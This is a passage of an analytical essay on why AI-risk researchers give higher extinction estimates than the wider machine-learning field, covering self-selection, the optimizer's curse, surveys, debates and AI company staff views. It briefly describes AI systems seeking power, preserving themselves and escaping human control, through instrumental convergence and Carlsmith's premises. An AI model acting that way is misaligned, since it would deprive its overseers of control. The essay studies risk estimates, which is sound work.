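|---|---|---|
| Most worried 50% | 5% | 21% |
| Most worried 38% | 10% | 30% |
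| Most worried 25% | 21% | 45% |
| Most worried 10% | 53% | 73% |
| Most worried 1% | 93% | 96% |

A threshold just under 10% is enough to reproduce Bensinger's median. The mean estimate above that threshold is 38%, close to his mean of 40%. This selection is mild, since more than a third of the field would qualify. If the community consisted of the most worried 1% of machine learning researchers, its median would be 96%, far higher than any survey of the community has found.

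Even less self-selection is needed to produce the gap on ESPAI's loss-of-control version of the question, the closest match to Bensinger's. Its median of 10% and mean of 19.4% imply a standard deviation of about 1.9 in log-odds, so the most worried 47% of respondents would have a median of 30%.

The same calculation works for other self-selected groups. The most worried 22% of the model field have a median estimate of 50% and a mean of 54%, close to what Kestin and Soares found for their Harvard audience. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap between that audience and ESPAI partly to self-selection, but also to differences in population, wording and answer format, and to AI progress between the two surveys.

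### The same figures without selection

Suppose instead that people join at random, and that studying the subject then raises everyone's log-odds by 2.1. Someone who started at 1% ends at 8%, and someone who started at 20% ends at 67%. The community's median is again 30%, and its mean is 39%.

| | Threshold | Shift | Bensinger's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Mean | 38% | 39% | 40% |
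| Share below 10% | 1% | 29% | at least 2 of 44 |
| Share at 90% or above | 4% | 10% | at least 2 of 44 |

The number of low estimates might distinguish the two explanations, though the medians and means can't. A threshold removes people with low estimates, while a shift keeps them and raises their estimates a little. With 44 respondents, the shift predicts about 13 answers below 10%, and the threshold predicts at most one.

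*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* prints about 29 of the 44 answers in its comments and notes. Two are clearly below 10%, at 5% and 2%, and about five more are at or near 10%, so a strict threshold is slightly wrong. The shift also looks doubtful. The printed answers average about 40%, the same as the full set, so the remaining 15 or so must also average about 40%. If nine of those were below 10%, the other six would have to average at least 85%. The true number of answers below 10% probably lies between the two predictions, and anyone can check it in Bensinger's published, anonymised spreadsheet.

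The survey of the 2026 summit's attendees offers a sharper comparison, because none of its 59 answers was below 5%. Shifting the model field to the attendees' median of 25% would put about 13 of the 59 below that level. A threshold that gives the same median puts the lowest answer at 7% and matches the attendees' mean of 34%. (The question covered every cause of disaster, which may have raised the lowest answers.)

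A missing lower tail shows that people with low estimates are absent, but it doesn't show that the attendees were worried before they studied the subject. Some people may have studied it, concluded that the risk was high, and gone to the summit for that reason, while others concluded that the risk was low and went back to their old work.

### Gradual selection

The chance of joining probably rises gradually with a person's estimate rather than jumping at a threshold. Suppose it is proportional to their odds raised to some power *k*. Someone with log-odds *x* has odds of e^*x*, so selection multiplies the bell curve by e^(*kx*). The result is another bell curve with the same standard deviation, σ, and a centre that is *k*σ² higher.

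To move the centre by 2.1 when σ is 2.4, *k* has to be 0.36. Compared with someone who gives a 5% chance of disaster, someone who gives 50% is then 2.9 times as likely to join, and someone who gives 1% is a little over half as likely. These modest differences produce exactly the same distribution of answers as if people had joined at random and study had then raised everyone's answer by 2.1. No single survey of the community, however large or well designed, could tell the two explanations apart. Researchers need other evidence, such as what people believed before they joined.

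*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) reposts an essay in which the economist Philip Trammell describes one way gradual selection could happen. People hear a first argument for an unusual claim. Those who find it weak stop listening, and the rest hear a second argument, and so on. How strong an argument seems depends partly on its real strength and partly on chance.

Suppose 1,000 people start hearing a case made up of five arguments, each argument persuades 80% of those who hear it, and anyone who rejects one stops listening. About 410 people hear the fifth argument and 328 accept it, so 80% of those who have heard the whole case believe it. But if all 1,000 had heard all five arguments, only the same 328, or 33%, would have accepted every one. Believers also feel secure when a sceptic rejects an argument, because most people who heard that argument accepted it.

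A commenter whom Noosphere89 quotes adds that weak claims early in an argument can shield later ones from scrutiny, because critics who would have found fault with the later claims give up before reaching them. Another reader objected that outsiders can judge the arguments for themselves, and had become more worried about AI after four years of reading critics who seemed to miss the main points. Noosphere89 replied that the selection effect is so strong and so hard to remove that arguments can provide only limited evidence. That seems too pessimistic for an argument with steps that anyone can check, but the worry is reasonable for a long chain of plausible guesses, which describes much of the case about advanced AI.

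### Correcting for selection

An analyst with a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from selection can correct the community's figure for selection. Let *C* be the community's log-odds, *F* the field's, and *s* the share of the gap due to selection. The corrected log-odds are *C* − *s*(*C* − *F*), which the analyst converts back to a probability.

A community median of 30% and a field median of 10% correspond to log-odds of −0.85 and −2.20. If selection accounts for half the gap, the corrected value is halfway between them, at −1.52, or about 18%.

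| Share of the gap due to selection | Corrected figure if the field's is 10% | Corrected figure if the field's is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| A quarter | 23% | 20% |
| Half | 18% | 13% |
| Three quarters | 13% | 8% |
| All | 10% | 5% |

The rule treats the rest of the gap as real knowledge that the field lacks. If social pressure or funding incentives also raised the community's estimates, the analyst should include those effects in *s*. The choice of survey can matter more than the choice of *s*. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's survey of the same community had a median of 10%, so there is no gap to correct if the field's figure is also 10%.

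AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* examines the same problem in forecasts of when AI would match humans. People working on general AI expected this about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did, and people who expect a technology soon have more reason to work on it. AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could also explain the difference. It argues that the selection bias is probably no larger than the gap, since there are few obvious reasons to expect other effects to narrow it.

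That limit is less certain for estimates of catastrophe. If studying AI risk tends to lower people's estimates, selection must have produced a difference larger than the gap. For example, if study lowered everyone's log-odds by 0.5, selection would have to account for 2.6 to leave a gap of 2.1. The corrected figure would then be below the field's.

AI Impacts also argues that most of the bias is in the smaller group, which is why the rule adjusts only the community's figure. If 1% of a field left to join the community, and their log-odds averaged 2.1 above everyone else's, the field's average would fall by only 0.02.

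The rule's main weakness is that the field is self-selected too. The technology may have frightened some people away from the field. If their absence makes the field's figure too low by 0.5 in log-odds, the 10% should be 15%, and the halfway figure rises from 18% to 22%.

### The optimizer's curse

People also overestimate a danger if they choose it from a list because it looks the largest. This is an example of an effect that *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named and analysed. Suppose three options are each worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three will average 0.85, because it is always the one with the most positive error.

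The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move apart. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler reported that when the values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 given in the original paper. At three standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.07. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the choice may be sound even though its estimated value is wrong.

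Self-selection could produce the gap on AI even if nobody had studied the dangers. Suppose everyone considers three dangers, the field's median for each is 5%, and the spread of 2.4 comes entirely from independent errors. If everyone then works on the danger they rate highest, the people who choose AI will have a median of about 27% for it, while machine learning researchers who chose their field for other reasons will stay at 5%. The example exaggerates the effect, because a pessimist about AI is probably also pessimistic about pandemics. If half of the variation came from general pessimism, the AI group's median would be about 18%.

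Rankings within AI risk have the same problem. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, reports medians between 10% and 12.5% for all five ways in which an AI catastrophe might happen, although individual answers varied greatly. When the medians are this close, the scenario a researcher ranks highest is likely to be one they have overestimated.

A simulation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum applies the curse to lists of existential risks. The blogger imagined a researcher who estimates the probability of 100 threats, is typically wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and picks the one with the highest estimate. In the median run, the researcher overestimated that threat's probability by a factor of 60,000. A threat that looked like a 1% risk had a true probability of about one in a million.

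This number comes from a short formula in which everything is measured in orders of magnitude, so a factor of 100 counts as 2. If the errors and the true risks both follow bell curves, with standard deviations *e* and *t*, the top estimate typically exceeds the average one by *m*√(*e*² + *t*²), where *m* is about 2.5 for 100 threats and 1.5 for ten. Error makes up a fraction *e*²/(*e*² + *t*²) of that excess, so the overestimate is *me*²/√(*e*² + *t*²) orders of magnitude.

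| Threats ranked | Typical error | Typical spread of true risks | Overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100-fold | 2.7-fold | 65,000-fold |
| 10 | 100-fold | 2.7-fold | 850-fold |
| 100 | 100-fold | 100-fold | 3,000-fold |
| 100 | 10-fold | 100-fold | 13-fold |
| 10 | 10-fold | 100-fold | 5-fold |
| 10 | 3-fold | 100-fold | 1.5-fold |

The top row uses the blogger's assumptions and nearly reproduces the simulation. Those assumptions put nine in ten of the true risks between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million. Because the differences between threats are small compared with the errors, the ranking is mostly noise. The blogger based the spread of true risks on the sizes of earthquakes, wars and similar events, but conceded that such data show variation within one kind of event, whereas the simulation compares different kinds of threat.

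The blogger varied the assumptions one at a time and still found overestimates of at least tenfold. Changing several at once makes a much bigger difference, as the lower rows show. The bottom row uses roughly the error that Ord claimed for his own estimates, a factor of three. The higher rows are more appropriate if, as Aird thought, the uncertainty might span orders of magnitude. The simulation is good evidence that a ranking can mislead badly, but the figure of 60,000 depends on its inputs and is little guide to how wrong the published estimates are.

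ESPAI provides a partial check on self-selection because its respondents did not choose AI by ranking a list of threats. Their median was still 5%. If the real risk is one in a million, some other error must have raised their answers by a factor of 50,000. The blogger suggests that people who never ranked threats may have adopted the number from those who did. Such imitation could explain some of the 5% answers, but the simulation provides no support for it.

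The blogger's point about uneven uncertainty is more persuasive. In a second simulation, estimates were typically off by a factor of 10 for half of the threats and by a factor of 100 for the other half. The top threat in the more uncertain half looked 175 times as dangerous as the top threat in the other half, although it was actually about a quarter as dangerous. Ord rates the risk from AI 100 times as high as the risk from nuclear war. If his estimate for AI is much less certain than his estimate for nuclear war, the true ratio is probably smaller.

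Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy moves each estimate towards what is typical for such options, and moves the noisiest estimates furthest. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for companies that test many changes to a product and launch the ones that look best. These companies can estimate the size of a typical effect from earlier tests. For human extinction there are no earlier outcomes to learn from, so the size of the correction depends on a guess about what a typical threat is like.

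## Evidence on selection, familiarity with the arguments and expertise

Researchers have tried to find out whether worry leads people to study AI risk or studying it makes them worried. They have compared people who know more and less about the subject, questioned an audience before and after a talk, and paid newcomers to examine the arguments. Comparisons by familiarity are inherently weak evidence on this question, because people who are already worried read more about AI risk.

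### Researchers who had thought more about the question

In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. On the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 9% among those who had thought about these impacts "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 5% among those who had thought about them little or very little.

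That is a difference of 0.63 in log-odds, compared with a gap of 2.1 between the median for Bensinger's respondents and the ESPAI median on the general version. Even if thinking caused all of the difference, it would explain only about 30% of the gap. Thinking could explain more if estimates keep rising with years of full-time work, since "a lot" of thought may mean only a few weeks of reading.

The clustering of answers at 5% and 10% may also exaggerate the difference. On the general version, a group could have a median of 9% with only about three more high answers per hundred people than the whole sample. On the long-run question, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% regardless of how much people had thought about the subject. The median for an extremely good outcome was higher among those who had thought more, at 15% compared with 10%.

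Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are already concerned. Their data can't separate these two effects. Still, the small difference is some evidence that a moderate amount of thought doesn't lead a typical machine learning researcher to the views typical of the risk-focused community.

### Familiarity with safety concepts

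Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested a more specific idea, that experts dismiss the danger because they don't know the literature on it. He asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the claim that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to seek power and preserve itself. Only 21% knew it well or a fair amount, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

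The experts who knew the term least were the most likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field also asked about "scalable oversight", ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this term, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

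Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, teaching experts the concepts should make them more worried. But the causation could run the other way, if people who are already worried seek out the research and others ignore it. Similarly, people who know astrology's concepts are probably more likely to believe in it, but few scientists would attribute astronomers' doubts to unfamiliarity with those concepts.

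The way Field recruited participants makes the correlation harder to interpret. He emailed 1,090 people and estimates that 10% responded. Most of the people he emailed had written papers for the NeurIPS conference, about 100 were doctoral students, and about 20 were his LinkedIn contacts. He also wrote to safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his project, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from that group. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so that part of the analysis probably included only seven of them.

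The few safety researchers in the sample could have produced most of the correlation. On a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, they averaged 1.57 and the academics averaged 3.27. If safety researchers made up 8% of the sample and were 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, the whole sample would show a correlation of about −0.16 between familiarity and agreement, even if familiarity made no difference among the other 92%. Field could check this by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers.

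Experts can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of the experts Field surveyed barely knew the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Some sceptics had specific objections, such as the claim that current neural networks can never lead to general AI.

ESPAI offers similar evidence. Grace and colleagues showed some respondents a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of these respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems. Many researchers evidently accept one of the community's main arguments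 without sharing its priorities.

Field also ran a small experiment that avoided self-selection into reading the arguments by randomly assigning each participant one of four short texts: an excerpt from Russell, an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, a passage from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a *Wired* article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

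The experiment was too small to show that experts hold stable worldviews, although Field takes its result as support for that view. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text. If people's first and second answers had a correlation of 0.8, the experiment would more likely than not have failed to detect an effect large enough to close a quarter of the gap between academics and safety researchers. The reading also took less than five minutes.

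### Before and after a talk

Kestin and Soares studied a longer exposure to the arguments, at the Harvard event of March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

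Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same band. The change depended on how much they already knew:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
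| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience started 34 points above the ESPAI mean of 16.2%, and the event added six. Whatever brought these people into the room, along with the differences in wording and date, mattered far more than what they heard there. A second question gives a similar picture. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the same statement. (Few of the attendees were undergraduates, and a figure of 93% leaves little room to rise.)

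Earlier reading could have persuaded the attendees to worry before they arrived. Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between prior familiarity and starting estimates, which seems to count against this. But people who know little about AI risk probably attend because the subject frightens them, while people who know a lot may come to argue. The two groups could then arrive with similar estimates even if reading about the subject makes most people more worried.

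The event's effect is also uncertain because there was no control group. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Soares was also a co-author of the study. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they were less impressed than those who answered both, the average change among everyone who took the first survey was smaller than the study measured.

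The newcomers' 12-point rise shows that a well-argued case can move people quickly. People who already knew the arguments well moved much less, so each further hour would not necessarily add another 12 points. The rise also doesn't show that the newcomers gained expertise or became more accurate, since a good speaker could have moved them in the other direction.

### Selection in both directions

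Sceptics of AI risk have little reason to take jobs in AI safety, and people who worry about the risk have a reason not to build AI. A worried forecaster may also switch to safety work and stop being counted as a generalist. Kestin and Soares mention such career choices as a possible reason why AI researchers' estimates are too low.

Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed graduates could go into machine learning. Half put the risk at 2% and half at 20%, for an average of 11%. Fifty join the risk-focused community, 45 of them from the more worried half, and their average is 18.2%. If everyone else enters machine learning, the field's average is 10.6%, close to the original. If another 100 worried graduates avoid AI altogether, the field's average drops to 9.5%. In this example, the graduates who avoid AI distort the field's average more than those who join the risk-focused community, and surveys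 of both groups miss them.

Some ESPAI results may reflect worried researchers leaving their field. On the long-run question, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The share was 54% among people with at least five years in their current field, 51% with at least ten and 48% with at least twenty. For departures to explain the whole decline, worried researchers would have to be about two thirds as likely as their colleagues to stay for twenty years.

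An exodus that large seems unlikely. Experience may have made people less worried, or older researchers may have been more sceptical from the start. The pattern is weaker for other measures of seniority. The share was 59% among researchers with at least 1,000 citations and 56% among those with at least 10,000, and Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference. There is therefore no sign that technical distinction greatly changes people's view of the risk.

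Incentives are harder to assess. In discussions of the XPT, critics pointed to safety researchers' jobs and standing as reasons they might overstate the danger. Defenders replied that hardly anyone would go into AI safety to become rich or famous, and that AI developers have at least as strong a reason to play the danger down.

The first reply is only partly convincing, because people may give up a better salary to join the field and still find it painful, ten years later, to conclude that their work was unnecessary. The second is stronger, because an explanation that works equally well against both sides doesn't help an outsider choose between them. Evidence that estimates change when people change jobs would be more useful. ESPAI's industry and academic respondents had equal median estimates, which suggests that simply working for a company doesn't lower estimates much.

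### Newcomers paid to study the arguments

Open Philanthropy gave the forecasting company Good Judgment a $231,000 contract for superforecasters to review a report by Joe Carlsmith, an Open Philanthropy analyst, on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. This was close to a direct test of the expertise explanation, because it had people with no stake in the question study the community's case.

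Carlsmith had broken the risk into six premises, estimated the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the results. He published the forecasters' answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023).

| Premise, up to 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building the relevant kind of AI becomes feasible | 65% | 80% |
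| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligning it is difficult | 40% | 58% |
| Misaligned systems cause failures on a very large scale | 65% | 25% |
| The failures leave humanity permanently without power | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The forecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to all three premises about the technology. The product of these three is 42% for the forecasters and 21% for Carlsmith, while the product of the other three is about 0.5% for the forecasters and 25% for him. (The product of all six of the forecasters' medians is 0.2%, lower than the 1% they gave overall.) The forecasters could therefore accept that alignment is hard and still doubt that a failure would overwhelm the rest of the world. Carlsmith is reluctant to defer to them on the last premise, partly because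 he regards it as largely a question of ethics.

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave an estimate one fifth of his. This is evidence against a simple expertise effect, in which anyone who reads the case carefully ends up near the existential-risk community's estimate. If the funder's views influenced the reviewers, they presumably moved the reviewers' estimate closer to Carlsmith's. But the project recorded no estimates from before the reviewers read the report, so it can't show how much reading it changed their views. The superforecasters were also not a sample of machine learning researchers.

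The reviews did not change Carlsmith's mind much either. He found most of the written arguments unpersuasive, was unsure how far to trust forecasters on long-term questions, and had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried. He did lower his estimate somewhat. He reasoned that higher numbers from the forecasters would have made him more confident, so to be consistent he should become less confident when their numbers were lower.

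Carlsmith also cited the XPT as a case in which superforecasters gave low numbers after engaging with the arguments in some depth. One participant disputed this in the comments, writing that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup. If that was typical, the XPT's lack of convergence is only weak evidence about how studying the arguments affects people's estimates.

The 2023 project by Rosenberg and colleagues is a better test, because the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it and the concerned experts spent a median of 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but the gap between their median estimates had narrowed by only about 8% in log-odds. Three of the six concerned experts who lowered their estimates attributed this to policymakers and the public starting to take notice of AI risk.

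Scientists often keep their views after working with opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveys scholars who had joined projects with opponents of their theories. About 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said that they had not, and 41% said that the answer was complicated. Researchers without a settled opinion might have changed their views more than the committed opponents in the AI project did. Even so, unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain a disagreement that remained after 80 hours of work on them.

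### Designs that would identify the cause

The most direct method is to measure people's views before they choose a career. Bensinger's survey and ESPAI questioned people who had already chosen. A researcher could instead question a large group of computer science students and repeat the survey years later. Let *J*₀ and *F*₀ be the average log-odds, at the start, of the students who later join the risk-focused community and of those who go into the broad field. Let *J*₁ and *F*₁ be the later averages for the same people. Then:

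*J*₁ − *F*₁ = (*J*₀ − *F*₀) + [(*J*₁ − *J*₀) − (*F*₁ − *F*₀)]

The first term on the right is selection at entry, and the second is the difference in how the two groups changed afterwards. Suppose the future members' estimates start at 15% and end at 30%, while the others' stay at 5%. The gap in log-odds is 1.2 at the start and 2.1 at the end, so selection at entry accounts for 58% of the final gap. The researcher would have to keep following people who quit, because if sceptical recruits drop out of the study when they leave their jobs, the members' average will rise even if nobody has changed their mind.

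The second term still combines study, private information and pressure from colleagues. It could also include changes that would have happened anyway, if the students who joined were already becoming worried. A safety fellowship with more good applicants than places could avoid this last problem by choosing among borderline candidates by lottery. Winners and losers would then start with similar views on average, so any later difference would be an effect of the fellowship.

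Randomly assigning reading material takes fewer resources. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of δ between two equal groups at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of individual changes. If the spread is 2.4, as in the selection model, and the correlation between first and second answers is 0.8, σ is about 1.5. Detecting an effect a quarter the size of the 2.1 gap would then take about 130 people per group, six times as many as Field had.

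Surveys of the public have already reached more people. AI Impacts polled around 570 for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, saw one of eleven arguments (one of them a control), then estimated it again. In the first of the four polls, people lowered their estimates much more often than they raised them, the opposite of what happened at Harvard.

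*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* shows how to choose the comparison groups. One group saw five headlines about AI's existential risks, another saw five about its immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. They were testing whether talk of existential risks distracts people from present harms, but the same design would separate the effect of reading about existential risks from the effect of reading anything about AI.

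A few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of work, so the best experiment would be to pay newcomers to study for weeks. The organisers could draw machine learning researchers at random from ESPAI's list of authors and offer enough money that even people with no interest in the subject would accept. They would record everyone's estimates, then randomly assign half the group to study AI risk and half to study an unrelated topic. The AI risk group would read the strongest arguments on both sides and receive the same pay whatever they concluded. A survey six months later would show whether any change in their estimates had lasted after the payments and discussions ended.

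## Whether AI company staff know something outsiders do not

People who work at the leading AI companies use models months before the public does and hear about accidents that may never reach the news. If what they learn is alarming, they have a good reason to give higher estimates than other machine learning researchers.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, according to Robins-Early, in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*. They wrote that the companies held a lot of non-public information about the risks and had only weak obligations to share it. Barrabi (2024) reports that the dangers they listed included a loss of control of AI systems "potentially resulting in human extinction". They asked for permission to reveal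 what they knew but did not reveal any of it, so outsiders couldn't judge how bad it was. More information has come out since, and the claim that staff know something outsiders do not is now easier to test.

### What staff and leaders have said

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity by 2030 (Fox LA, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him and gave a numerical estimate, which the table lists with other published estimates. Irving's and Williams's estimates come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Nanda's from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite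 safety risk*, and the rest from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

| Person | Position | What they estimated | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Anthropic | Human extinction within a decade | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | Human extinction from AI | At least 10% |
| Marcus Williams, September 2026 (second-hand) | OpenAI | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
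| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction, no period given | About 50% |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Chief executive, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI | Catastrophe from AI | Up to 20% |

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same week, gave no figure in his statement. He wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, and that most people could then die.

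Fortune (2026) misleadingly described Hubinger's figure as close to the 10% median on ESPAI's loss-of-control question. Hubinger was estimating the chance of extinction within ten years, while the ESPAI question has no deadline and includes disempowerment. LEAP is a better comparison, and its median expert gave a 5% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is rapid. Hubinger's probability is more than twice as high, for a worse event over a shorter period.

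These six people are not a representative sample, because an employee who thinks the risk is 1% has little reason to post about it, and few journalists would report it. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", while Roman Yampolskiy, a university researcher, has put it at 99.99%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives both views and quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023 and puts the risk at 10% to 20%. Hinton said that anyone who offers such probabilities is giving a "gut feeling", which is not how a person with decisive inside evidence would usually describe it.

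GDN Online reports that Hubinger also called the risk from current models "low". His 10% is therefore a forecast about systems that nobody has built. He may know from his work how fast such systems are coming and how well safety methods are working, but he can't have observed the systems themselves.

### What the claim predicts

If private information explains the gap, staff should be more worried than outsiders who were equally concerned to begin with. Their estimates should also rise after they join a company, although pressure from new colleagues could have the same effect. Outsiders' estimates should rise to match once the information becomes public. If the gap exists only because people who were already worried are more likely to join, none of these patterns should appear.

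### Staff compared with other worried people

Bensinger's 2021 survey went to OpenAI and DeepMind as well as to research institutes, so it offers a rough test of the first prediction. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* identifies only one answer as coming from OpenAI, and it was 30%, the same as the overall median. The five MIRI respondents had a median of 70%. Six people at FHI gave much lower answers: one said 40%, one 15%, and the other four 10% or very near it. Neither institute built frontier models, so neither had unreleased ones of its own, yet the gap between their answers was larger than the gap between Bensinger's median and ESPAI's.

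Anyone can calculate the company and non-company medians from Bensinger's spreadsheet, but the result would be very uncertain because only 27 respondents named an affiliation. If ten of the 27 worked at OpenAI and log-odds had the spread of 2.4 used in the selection model, the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about ±1.9, nearly as large as the gap of 2.1 to be explained.

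In ESPAI, industry and academic respondents had the same median of 5% for extinction. Grace and colleagues also report that industry respondents were slightly more hopeful on the long-run question, with a median of 12.75% for an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% among academics. But the industry group covers every employer from banks to chip makers, so these results are not good evidence that staff at frontier companies lack private information. Suppose 62% of the other industry respondents gave an extremely bad long-run outcome a probability below 10%, as in the whole sample. Frontier staff could then make up as much as 19% of the industry group, and all answer 10% or more, without moving its median from 5%.

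LEAP's panel includes 20 employees of leading AI companies, but its published comparisons group people by profession, not employer. Splitting the industry members' answers about catastrophe by employer would be a fairer test than any of these, because everyone answered the same question.

No AI company appears to have published a survey asking its staff for a probability of catastrophe. The nearest thing is a petition. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond human ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing it down. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a count of signatures by employer, with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

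| Employer | Signatures | Staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

All three companies have unreleased models, so private information would explain the differences between them only if Anthropic's staff knew something far more frightening than Google's. It seems more likely that Anthropic, which was founded on worries about safety, hires more worried people, or that its staff found it easier to sign because their chief executive had.

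The share of staff who are worried is at least the 4% who signed across the three companies, and probably well above it. Many employees may not have seen the petition, and the staff counts include lawyers and salespeople. Even with senior executives supporting the petition, almost a quarter of signatories were anonymous (267 of the 1,134 on a list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July). But according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so signing was hardly an act of defiance.

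### Before and after joining

Nobody seems to have recorded staff members' estimates both before they joined an AI company and afterwards, so interviews are the next best evidence. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier companies, four who used to, and nine academics. They had invited 182 people, and found ten of the 25 through personal networks and recommendations.

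The company researchers mostly saw a clear path from current systems to AI that does AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One former company researcher put this down to "first-person experience" of progress, saying that people inside remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and which objections turned out to be false. That experience is a reason to take staff seriously, but not much of it is private. Outsiders could also use each generation of models, if somewhat later, and could have tracked which objections failed, so part of the staff's advantage may be that they paid closer attention.

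Some of the petition's signatories also say their views changed on the job. Matthew Rahtz, who has spent three years at Google testing what AI can do, called the recent pace "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also at Google, wrote that progress keeps surprising her however often she updates her predictions. Both were talking about the speed of AI progress, though, which can shock someone without raising their estimate of the risk of extinction.

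Several of the best-known insiders were worried long before they could have seen the models of 2026. Hubinger and Christiano both advised Bensinger on the wording of his questions in 2021. Amodei and three of Anthropic's other founders signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). Their estimates may have risen since, but what they learned at work can't be why they first became concerned. Company researchers gave Field and colleagues a similar account of their coworkers, describing "deep believers" who leave academia to join the labs.

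### How long the facts stay private

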